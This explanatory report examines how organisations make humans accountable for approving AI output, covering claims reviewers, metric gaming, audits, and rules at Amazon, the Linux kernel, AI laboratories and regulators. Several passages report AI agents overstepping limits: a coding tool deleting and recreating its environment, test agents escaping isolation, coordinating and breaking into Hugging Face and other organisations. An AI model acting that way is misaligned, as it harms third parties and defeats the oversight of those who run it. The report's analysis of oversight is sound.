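| Period measured | 90 days | Nine months |
| Change in prescribing | None detectable | 11.1% lower |

The trials differed in several ways, and nobody can say how much each difference contributed. The warning of a review is the most obvious candidate, since it fits the evidence that people check more when they expect questions. A single letter that asks for nothing is easier to ignore than several that warn of a review, but repetition alone might have made the difference. The drugs also differed, and a doctor can't easily take a dependent patient off an opioid within 90 days. Some of the most extreme prescribers may also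 have been committing fraud, in which case they would already have known that their prescribing was unusual before they saw a graph of it.

The quetiapine letters also reduced some good prescribing. Among patients these doctors already treated, those with a poor reason for taking the drug received 5.9% less of it, while those with a reason that medical guidelines support received 2.4% less. The researchers found no sign of harm in hospital admissions or emergency visits.

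A letter like this to claims reviewers would probably have a similar side effect. If the insurer tells Ana that she approves more than her colleagues, she can respond by reading more carefully or, much more easily, by rejecting more. The insurer would do better to tell her that she missed four of her last ten seeded errors, all four in burst-pipe claims, and that someone will look at a few of her files next month.

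Comparing reviewers with their colleagues also can't reveal a problem they all share. If all ten reviewers spend only a minute on each file, none of them stands out, so none gets a letter.

### Gaming the measures

Once reviewers know that a number affects their pay or their job, some will try to improve the number without reviewing more carefully. Suppose the insurer decides that its reviewers approve too much and requires each to reject at least eight recommendations a week, because the tool makes eight errors in an average weekly queue. A reviewer who catches 20% of errors finds 1.6 a week and needs about 6.4 more rejections, and the quickest way to get them is to reject correct recommendations.

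If all ten did this, they would reject 64 correct recommendations a week and still approve 64 wrong ones. Each would have an approval rate of 98%, the same as a perfect reviewer's. A perfect reviewer would also miss the quota in about 45% of weeks, because the tool had made fewer than eight errors.

A minimum review time is also easy to get around. A reviewer can open a claim, do something else for five minutes and then approve it, and the software will record a careful check. If the insurer rewards accurate rejections, she can reject only the claims where the error is obvious and approve all the doubtful ones.

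People may also act in ways that the approval rate doesn't count. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks entirely. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still received. A claims reviewer could similarly avoid approving or rejecting awkward files by sending them back for "more information", so the insurer should count those files too.

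Some measures are harder to game in combination. A reviewer can lengthen her review times by sitting idle, but this doesn't help her catch seeded errors. She can catch every seeded error by rejecting everything, but this makes her rejections less accurate. To do well on both error detection and rejection accuracy, she has to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, as her job requires, or learn to recognise the seeded errors, which the insurer can make difficult.

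The Office of Evaluation Sciences looked for gaming in the quetiapine trial and detected none. The insurer would still be wise to keep easily faked measures out of bonuses and use them only to decide whose files to look at. A reviewer has less reason to fake five minutes of reading if spending only one minute leads, at worst, to a few questions about her claims that she can answer.

### From a pattern to a case review

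Even data that nobody has manipulated will produce false alarms. Suppose the insurer tracks all six measures and sets the threshold for each so that 5% of careful reviewers would be flagged by chance. If the measures were independent, a careful reviewer would have about a 26% chance of being flagged on at least one each quarter (1 − 0.95⁶). An insurer with ten careful reviewers could expect to flag two or three of them. Stricter thresholds would reduce these false alarms but miss more careless reviewers.

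Sacarny and colleagues found that 21% of the extreme prescribers they identified had already been investigated for fraud or abuse. They treat this as a sign that their method picked out the right people, which seems fair. But nobody had investigated the other 79%. Some of them may have committed fraud or abuse undetected, and others may have had unusually ill patients.

A flag should therefore lead to a review of a sample of the reviewer's files. Suppose Ana's median time falls from five minutes to two. The insurer picks 20 of her claims at random and mixes them with 20 from a colleague who does similar work. An auditor then looks for skipped checks in all 40, as in a process audit, without knowing who reviewed each claim.

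Twenty files are enough for this purpose. If the auditor detects 60% of skipped checks and wrongly reports 10% of proper ones, as assumed earlier, he or she would report about seven skipped checks for a reviewer who skips half of them and about two for a reviewer who skips none.

The insurer then asks Ana about the files before it decides anything. Her median time may have fallen because she moved to a queue of phone-screen claims in March, because the software now displays the invoice on the first page and she no longer needs to look for it, or because she has 600 claims a week while two colleagues are ill. It may also have fallen because she stopped reading. Only that last cause is a reason to talk about her conduct. If she has stopped reading, the evidence for a penalty is the set of files with skipped checks, because she can examine and dispute those files but not a median.

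The case review can also clear someone whose approval pattern looked bad. The insurer should record that result and stop flagging that person for the same reason. Otherwise, Ben will be flagged every quarter for approving 99.6% of his easy claims, and he may start rejecting a few to avoid this.

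## What do companies, AI laboratories and regulators require now?

The insurer can design its own mix of named individuals, audits and pattern reviews, but many organisations also have to follow rules written by a regulator, an industry body or a project's leaders. Most of these rules specify who must approve AI output, but far fewer specify how to verify that the approver checked it.

### Amazon's disputed rule

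In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't pay, see prices or open their accounts. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* then reported that a briefing note for a meeting about recent outages listed AI-assisted changes as one factor in a "trend of incidents". According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, added in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

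Other outlets, including Ars Technica in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), repeated this as fact. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* called it a new requirement, separate from Amazon's ordinary code reviews.

In a public statement, Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false". It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

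Internal documents suggest that managers at least considered more scrutiny. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and that someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from the later one. CNBC obtained a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. He may have announced a rule that the company then dropped, or the newspaper may have mistaken a proposal for a decision. Either way, Amazon is not known to require senior sign-off in its shop.

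Its cloud division may be different. The newspaper had reported that an AI coding tool called Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption there in December 2025 by deciding to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about the division, describes the proposed remedy as mandatory peer review of AI-generated changes to live systems.

Amazon also disputes the cause of the shop's outages. It says that none of the recent ones involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and describes it as a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far.

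Amazon's description of the failure as a user error plays down the tool's part in it. If Ana denied the burst-pipe claim because the insurer's tool classified the damage as gradual, the insurer could also call that a user error, and investigators who stopped there would never examine the tool. Amazon did blame its own systems for the size of the failure, and it says it has updated its internal guidance.

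Senior sign-off might not have prevented this outage. The senior engineer would have seen a change made by a person, and would have known that AI was involved only if the junior engineer said so. A senior engineer who trusted the same wiki would have made the same mistake. The reported rule would also have added a second approver who could see the first one's work, and the chemical-plant experiments found loafing under that arrangement.

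### Signing for code in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers and on Android phones. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and the maintainer of that part of the kernel decides whether to accept it. According to *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel's documentation, an AI tool must not add the "Signed-off-by" line to a patch, because only a human can legally certify where the code came from. A person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility for the code.

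Contributors who sign a Linux kernel patch certify, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code. They don't certify that the code works, and people who have examined a patch use a separate "Reviewed-by" line. The duty to check AI-generated code comes from the kernel's policy on AI, not from the signature.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. The policy has some force because maintainers can question contributors about their work. A maintainer who has doubts can ask for a more detailed explanation or extra testing, move the patch down the queue, or reject it. If contributors can't defend their work, maintainers may reject the whole series of patches without a detailed review.

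This comes closer than most workplace rules to the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking. Contributors know before they start that a well-informed person may ask them how the code works. The rule also resembles the process audit in which someone asks Ana what the plumber thought had happened. A contributor who pasted in a chatbot's answer without reading it will struggle to explain it.

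But contributors may also rely on the maintainer to find their mistakes. The guidelines acknowledge that tools can increase the number of contributions while maintainers' time remains scarce. A maintainer who has to read twice as many patches is less likely to question each contributor closely.

The Linux kernel's guidelines ask contributors to say which tools they used, which parts of the patch those tools affected and how they tested the result. Someone who generated most of the code from a few prompts should include the prompts. Spelling corrections and mechanical changes, such as renaming a variable, are exempt. The version of the kernel's AI policy that came with Linux 7.0 also asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model. Maintainers could use these labels to find out whether patches written with a particular tool cause more problems than others, although the policy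 doesn't ask them to.

A later version adds a procedure for finding bugs with AI. The assistant should try to reproduce the bug, write and test a fix, and state what it couldn't test. It must never send anything itself. The documentation explains that many unverified bug reports are invalid and waste too much of maintainers' time.

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the kernel's policy on AI code grew out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers, where the developer Sasha Levin promised to write down what they had agreed but did not commit to enforcing it. Enforcement depends largely on contributors' honesty, because a maintainer often can't tell whether AI wrote a patch unless the contributor says so. This weakens the disclosure rule more than the responsibility rule, because contributors answer for a patch whoever or whatever wrote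 it.

### Who approves a model at an AI laboratory?

An AI laboratory's most important approvals are for whole models. The published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly cover models that could be very dangerous, so they contain less detail about who approves an ordinary training run or test.

Anthropic has been the most specific about who is responsible. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving relevant decisions to train or deploy models. Staff could also report possible breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. When Anthropic updated the policy in 2024, it publicly named the officer, announcing that co-founder Jared Kaplan would take over from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish.

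Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July describes the aims of its governance commitments as similar to those of the previous policy. It adds Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. Anthropic publishes these reports with some redactions, so whoever approves a model knows that the company will have to defend the reasoning in public, although Anthropic need not name who made each judgement.

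Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review these reports. According to Anthropic (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be financially independent of the company, has been able since April to request an external review and to approve the company's choice of reviewer. The reform in Gujarat went further, because factories there lost the right to choose their own auditors, while Anthropic still selects its reviewers subject to the Trust's approval.

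Anthropic also has a plan that resembles pattern review. It wants to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. These searches could show whether the same engineer keeps approving risky changes at two in the morning. But the company describes its roadmap goals as public goals on which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments.

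The policy also makes recommendations for the whole industry once AI can automate much of AI research. One is that a laboratory should use controls or monitoring to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round its rules on how they may use its models. Including the chief executive is sensible, because a chief executive who approves a release may have more to gain from it than anyone. However, Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

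In an earlier review, in 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed some evaluations of its models three days late. It decided that the delay had posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. This may well have been the right decision, and the company deserves credit for publishing the breach. But the breach led to a looser rule, and the report doesn't mention any consequence for a person. If the insurer found that reviewers were skipping checks for lack of time, it might reasonably change the quota too, but it would be better if someone other than the quota's author decided.

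OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 makes one person, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, responsible for the final decision on whether to deploy a model with potentially severe risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising its rules, so this arrangement may have changed.

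Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 assigns comparable decisions to corporate bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council. A committee may know more than any one executive, but an outsider can't tell from the framework which member would have to explain a bad decision, and each could point out that the others had agreed. The company could reduce this problem by naming one member to answer for each decision and recording who disagreed.

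### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, failures occurred at a lower level than these policies mostly address. During a test of their hacking skills, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

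Someone presumably approved each of these tests, or at least the environment it ran in. A person reviewing a test environment is in a similar position to a claims reviewer, because a badly isolated environment can look just like a safe one until an agent gets out of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer pause in its largest planned run of this kind, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

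A pause is expensive, so it gives a company a reason to be more careful next time, but it affects everyone at once. The changes that received attention were pauses and tighter technical controls. Little has been made public about who approved the faulty tests, who must approve the next ones or whether anyone will audit those approvals. METR's investigation concerned the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration", in the words of its title. A different investigation would be needed to establish whether the people who set up the tests had the time and information to see the danger.

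Some outside auditing may follow. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this commitment. Evaluators inside a laboratory can see decisions as people make them, so they are not limited to what a finished report includes. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that their effectiveness will depend heavily on who chooses and pays them, and on whether anyone checks their work.

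On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A board committee gives the auditor someone to report to besides the managers who approved the work. But the accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment rather than a penalty.

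### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has detailed requirements for human oversight of what it calls high-risk systems. These systems include software that sorts job applicants, scores people's credit, or assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. The Act's list doesn't mention household insurance claims, so the requirements probably wouldn't apply to the insurer's tool.

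Article 14 requires the system's maker to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, a term the article itself uses.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also monitor how the system performs and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

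This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs. Authority gives her causal power, and competence and support should help her understand the case. If the Act applied to Ana's work, an insurer that trained her well but gave her one minute per claim could hardly say it had supported her. The articles cover the overseer's own aims in much less detail. An employer could appoint a competent person with full authority to reject recommendations and still pay her a bonus for clearing the queue.

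Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people, so this is one case in which the Act links individual decisions to named people.

Having two people check the match separately should help, but both still start from the match the system proposed. If two similar-looking brothers confuse the software, they may confuse both reviewers too. The EU or a member state can also drop the two-person requirement if it considers it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where someone could lose their freedom because of a false match.

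The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. Once they apply, a company that fails in its duties as a user of a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine falls on the company, which has to decide for itself what should happen to a reviewer who approved everything.

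### Medical decisions in California

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, covers the kind of decision that caused trouble at NaviHealth and Cigna. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

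The requirement to consider the patient's history matters most, because a doctor could satisfy a rule that only demanded a signature by clicking a button. Under SB 1120, a doctor who never opened the patient's record would have difficulty showing that she had considered that history. The law also prohibits tools from basing decisions solely on group data. A tool may compare a patient with others, but it can't deny care merely because similar patients went home after 17 days.

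Under an older part of the same legislation, a health plan that refuses a treatment must include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision in its written reply to the treating provider. The treating doctor can then phone and ask why. This is a better check than recording the name in a database, because the doctor knows the patient and can tell whether the reviewer has read the file. It won't work if few doctors have time to call, just as few of Cigna's patients were expected to appeal.

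SB 1120 also lets the state's regulators inspect the tools and requires health plans to review the tools' performance and results periodically. It doesn't itself require anyone to recheck a random sample of the physicians' decisions. It might not have helped Frances Walter, the patient with the shattered shoulder, even if she had lived in California after it took effect, because federal law largely overrides state rules for private Medicare plans like hers.

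### Senior managers in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named senior managers accountable at banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve people before they take the most senior jobs, and each of these managers has a written statement of their responsibilities. If a firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can act against that manager personally, provided they can show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

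The regime also makes firms certify that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs, and its conduct rules require most employees to act with due skill, care and diligence. If the insurer were British, these rules would cover Ana as well as her managers, although regulators are far more likely to pursue an executive over a badly run claims process than a reviewer over one unread invoice.

Regulators sometimes penalise individual managers for technology failures. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed a supplier properly before a disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. The case didn't involve AI, but it shows that a manager can be held responsible for the process around a system without having approved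 each thing the system did.

The regime could therefore encourage the other two measures. The regulator has to prove its case, but a senior manager will still want evidence that she took reasonable steps. Audit results, catch rates on seeded errors and records of how long reviewers spent on each claim would help her if she acted on them. They would help the regulator instead if they showed for six months that reviewers had stopped reading the files and she did nothing.

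British regulators apply these existing rules to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, doesn't plan AI-specific rules, but the law firm Ropes & Gray says firms should be able to show how they govern AI in practice. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reported that Members of Parliament criticised regulators in January 2026 for not doing enough, and that the FCA agreed to share examples of good practice.

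The FCA published the first set on 19 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), one of its themes was that firms should establish who is accountable for an AI system before they deploy it, with human oversight and senior managers personally responsible. The FCA also said that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Near-miss reports could be useful to the insurer, since a reviewer who catches a strange denial of a burst-pipe claim has found a fault before it harmed a customer.

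BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what regulators expect. "Reasonable steps" is a flexible standard, which helps when technology changes quickly, but a manager may not learn what was reasonable until something has gone wrong. She might respond by demanding a signature for everything, because signatures are easy to produce as evidence.

In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, also published in October, 86% of 196 firms said they used AI. Among the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. These firms don't represent the whole industry, but the results suggest that it is already common in British finance for a person to approve a machine's proposal.

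### Why supervisors doubt the human in the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve what an AI system proposes before it takes effect, as every approver discussed so far does. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (May 2026), Alexander reported that officials thought a human in the loop was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. The officials said that firms should instead assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have before using AI.

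The officials came from the Bank of England and an international body. One version of the article identifies the body as the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, and another as Iosco, an organisation of securities regulators.

In late 2025, the Bank of England met banks and insurers to discuss obstacles to using AI. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that AI agents, which can carry out many steps by themselves, had challenged the idea of keeping a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring whole systems and on limiting what those systems can do.

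Industry and academic experts had a similar debate in February 2026. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member thought that errors could become harder to detect as firms use more AI, and that firms might need to monitor a system's individual parts in real time instead of its outputs. These were the members' own views, and the Bank warns readers not to take them as a guide to its policy.

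Supervisors have good reason to doubt that approvers will catch problems. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, and a reviewer who checks one claim at a time may never see that a tool makes the same mistake in hundreds of others. Someone responsible for the whole process can change the tool, the workload or the rules.

But that person still depends on somebody or something to check individual outputs and find out what is going wrong. Overall accountability is a reason to test whether reviewers catch errors and to replace them with a better control if they don't, but a poor reason to remove them before the insurer has found one. By June, a workshop in the same group was combining the approaches. The Bank of England minutes describe a case study that used a human in the loop, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and auditable records of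 decisions.

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation published in June, also suggests having a human in the loop to approve individual decisions where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. But it says that oversight is meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The EU's articles largely leave incentive to employers.

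The FSB's suggestions include all three measures in some form:

- **Names:** firms should document which staff are responsible at each stage of a system's life. The people who monitor it after deployment should not be those who designed it.
- **Checks:** people should periodically spot-check the output of generative AI.
- **Patterns:** firms should track when people override AI recommendations, and investigate anyone who approves them all without changes or overrides them unusually often.

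It also recommends performance measures that reward the quality of people's oversight decisions, which a firm can't measure without rechecking decisions or planting errors.

The spot checks test whether the AI's output is consistent and stable over time, but the insurer needs random audits of approvals to test whether the reviewer noticed when it wasn't. An auditor could do both with the same file by recording what the AI recommended and what the reviewer did about it.

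For AI agents, the FSB proposes human approval of high-risk actions and suggests dual authorisation for payments above a certain value. It also wants firms to give each agent its own identifier. The identifier would help an investigator trace which agent made a payment, but it wouldn't make the agent accountable in the way a person can be. Its consultation says that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

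The FSB's practices are voluntary, and firms can choose among them according to their size and the risks they face. The FSB (2026) invited comments until 22 July and planned to publish a final version in October.

### How the rules compare

| Rule or policy | Who is named | Audit of approvals | Review of patterns | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's reported rule, which it denies | A senior engineer for each AI-assisted change | None reported | None reported | None reported |
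| Linux kernel | The person who submits each patch | No random audit, but maintainers can question any patch | None required | Rejection or extra scrutiny |
| Anthropic | A Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | External review of some Risk Reports | Planned analysis of development logs | Mostly public criticism |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | The chief executive or a delegate | Board can review decisions | None specified for approvers | Board can reverse a decision |
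| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Committees | None specified for approvers | None specified for approvers | None specified for individuals |
| White House accord | A board committee | External auditor | None reported | None in law |
| EU AI Act | Overseers whom the employer assigns, with names logged for remote identification | None required | Monitoring of the system | Fines for the company |
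| California | The professional responsible for each refusal of care | Regulators can inspect the tool | Periodic review of the tool's results | Penalties for the health plan |
| UK senior managers regime | A senior manager for each area | None specified for AI approvals | None specified for AI approvals | Fines and bans for individuals |
| FSB consultation | Responsible staff at each stage | Spot checks of AI output | Investigation of unusual approval or override patterns | Performance measures, not binding |

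Naming a responsible person is by far the most common measure, but how senior that person is varies. Linux and California name the person who handled a particular patch or patient, while Britain and OpenAI name somebody much more senior. None of the four clearly names the person in between, who would receive ten reviewers' reports of odd denials of burst-pipe claims. Britain's regime might do so indirectly if a senior manager delegates the job, and the FSB's lists of responsible staff could include that person.

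Naming a responsible person is probably popular because the requirement is easy to write and compliance is easy to prove. An insurer can show a regulator 4,000 signatures a week. To show that its reviewers catch 80% of the tool's errors, it has to plant errors or pay people to redo the work, and it may find that they catch only 20%. A company that expects to have to disclose such a result has some reason not to run the test.

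The two rules that let an outsider question the named person are more promising than one would expect from their modest penalties. A Linux maintainer can ask a contributor to explain a patch, and a California doctor can phone the person who refused a treatment, without waiting for a disaster. The insurer could do the same by printing the reviewer's name and extension on every denial letter, so that the customer with the burst pipe, or her plumber, could call to ask about page six. It would still need random audits to catch claims that the tool wrongly recommended paying, because those customers have no reason to call.

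## What do these measures cost in money, speed and morale?

Recording a reviewer's name costs an insurer almost nothing. The insurer also has to pay for enough time for her to read the file, and for someone else's time to check whether she did.

### Money

Auditing 200 approvals a week at ten minutes each takes just over 33 hours, which is as long as one reviewer spends checking claims. The insurer therefore needs about one auditor for every ten reviewers. With plausible assumptions about the other tasks, the weekly bill looks like this:

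| Task | Assumption | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing approvals | 200, at ten minutes each | 33.3 |
| Writing reasons | 30 seconds on each of 4,000 claims | 33.3 |
| Seeded errors | 50, each taking 15 minutes to prepare and five to review | 16.7 |
| Disputed findings | Four, at half an hour each | 2.0 |
| Case reviews after an unusual pattern | Three a quarter, with 40 files each | 1.5 |
| Total | | 86.8 |

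The measures take up 22% of the ten reviewers' working time, or a little over two full-time posts. At $50 an hour, this costs about $4,340 a week. Thirty seconds of typing per claim costs as much as the whole audit because reviewers do it for every claim.

Whether this is good value depends on how much the catch rate improves. If reviewers now catch half of the tool's 80 weekly errors, the cost of preventing each additional error would be:

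| Catch rate rises from 50% to | Errors prevented a week | Cost per error prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4 | $1,085 |
| 60% | 8 | $543 |
| 80% | 24 | $181 |

These figures assume that the insurer already pays its reviewers for enough hours to check every claim properly. If they have spent only a minute on each file and the insurer has given them other work for the rest of the week, proper checks will take another 267 hours a week, or nearly seven posts. The audits would then cost little compared with the checks they are meant to enforce. Naming the person responsible can also raise the price of the work itself. British audit firms, for example, charged more after partners began signing in their own names.

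The insurer doesn't receive all of the benefit either. Suppose the measures prevent 24 errors a week, half of them wrong payments and half wrong denials, each involving $1,000. The insurer saves $12,000 on the wrong payments but pays $12,000 more to customers it would have wrongly denied, so it has spent $4,340 on the measures and saved nothing on claims. Customers gain $12,000. The insurer should also face fewer appeals and lawsuits, but this saves it little if few customers appeal, as Cigna expected of its patients.

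An insurer could make its audit programme pay for itself by auditing only approved claims. Reviewers would soon learn that they never get into trouble for wrongly denying a claim, and customers with valid claims would be worse off than before the audits began. A regulator that wants insurers to audit approvals should therefore require them to audit denials as well.

### Why a named approver becomes a bottleneck

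Reviewers do some of the extra work themselves. Checking 400 claims takes Ana 33 hours and 20 minutes a week. Writing reasons and reviewing five seeded errors add 3 hours and 45 minutes, which leaves her less than three spare hours in a 40-hour week.

That sounds manageable, but queues lengthen sharply as a person approaches full load. In the simplest standard model, claims arrive at random and the time each takes varies a lot. If a check takes s minutes on average and the approver is busy for a share ρ of her time, the average wait before she starts on a claim is

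s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

At 80% load, she has 12 spare minutes an hour to clear a backlog, and at 95% she has three. She can't save up the quiet minutes, so a slow morning doesn't help her when ten claims arrive together after lunch. If every check took the same time, the wait would be half as long, but it would rise just as steeply with load.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, one approver with her own queue | Average wait, ten approvers sharing a queue |
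|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes | 48 minutes |

An insurer can make one named person answer for each decision without choosing that person in advance. The software can give the oldest waiting claim to whichever reviewer is free and record her name when she takes it. Only one person answers for each claim, and customers wait far less time than they would if each claim were assigned to a reviewer in advance.

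A rule that reserves approval for one person loses this advantage. If a senior engineer needs half an hour to examine each change and is busy 95% of the time, a change waits an average of nine and a half working hours before she looks at it. The sign-off rule that Amazon denied introducing could have caused delays like this in any team with only one senior engineer.

Absences are worse. If Ana takes a week's holiday and nobody covers for her, she returns to 400 unchecked claims. With six hours and 40 minutes to spare each week, she would need five weeks to catch up, or nearly 13 with the extra writing and seeded errors. In practice, she would probably clear the backlog sooner by checking each claim less thoroughly.

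### What happened when a software company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within 12 months. Productivity meant the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got accepted. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

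The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. Because the number of developers also grew, total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

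The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month and roughly doubled the number she approved without comment. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, these figures imply approximately the following:

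| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 150 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 100 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody looked at rose about ninefold. An approval without comments isn't necessarily careless, since the reviewer may have read the change and found nothing wrong. But when approvals double and comments stay flat, it is more likely that people were reading less.

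The measured quality of the code didn't get worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly across the company, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewer may have caught what people would have caught, or human reviews may not have been catching much before. He et al. conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly. Many defects never lead to a reversal, and code that nobody understands may take years to cause trouble.

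Developers chose when to start using AI, so it's unclear exactly how much of the extra output AI caused. The study's main estimate of the change in output within each developer is 1.46 times, well below the raw figure of 2.09. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, both of which favour higher output. The effect on review is simpler to interpret, because reviewers faced the extra changes whatever had caused them.

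AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. But an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. An employer who assumes that AI-written changes take no longer to review than others will hire too few reviewers.

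Human review is patchy in public projects too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 AI-generated pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some of them without recording it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public code from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among the most automated contributors, called "fleet operators" in the study, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so people who submit a lot of code may always have had less of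 it reviewed.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), most developers already used AI to help them understand changes, but the results did not support the idea that having AI review code solves the problem of review volume. This may be because overloaded teams are more likely to adopt AI review.
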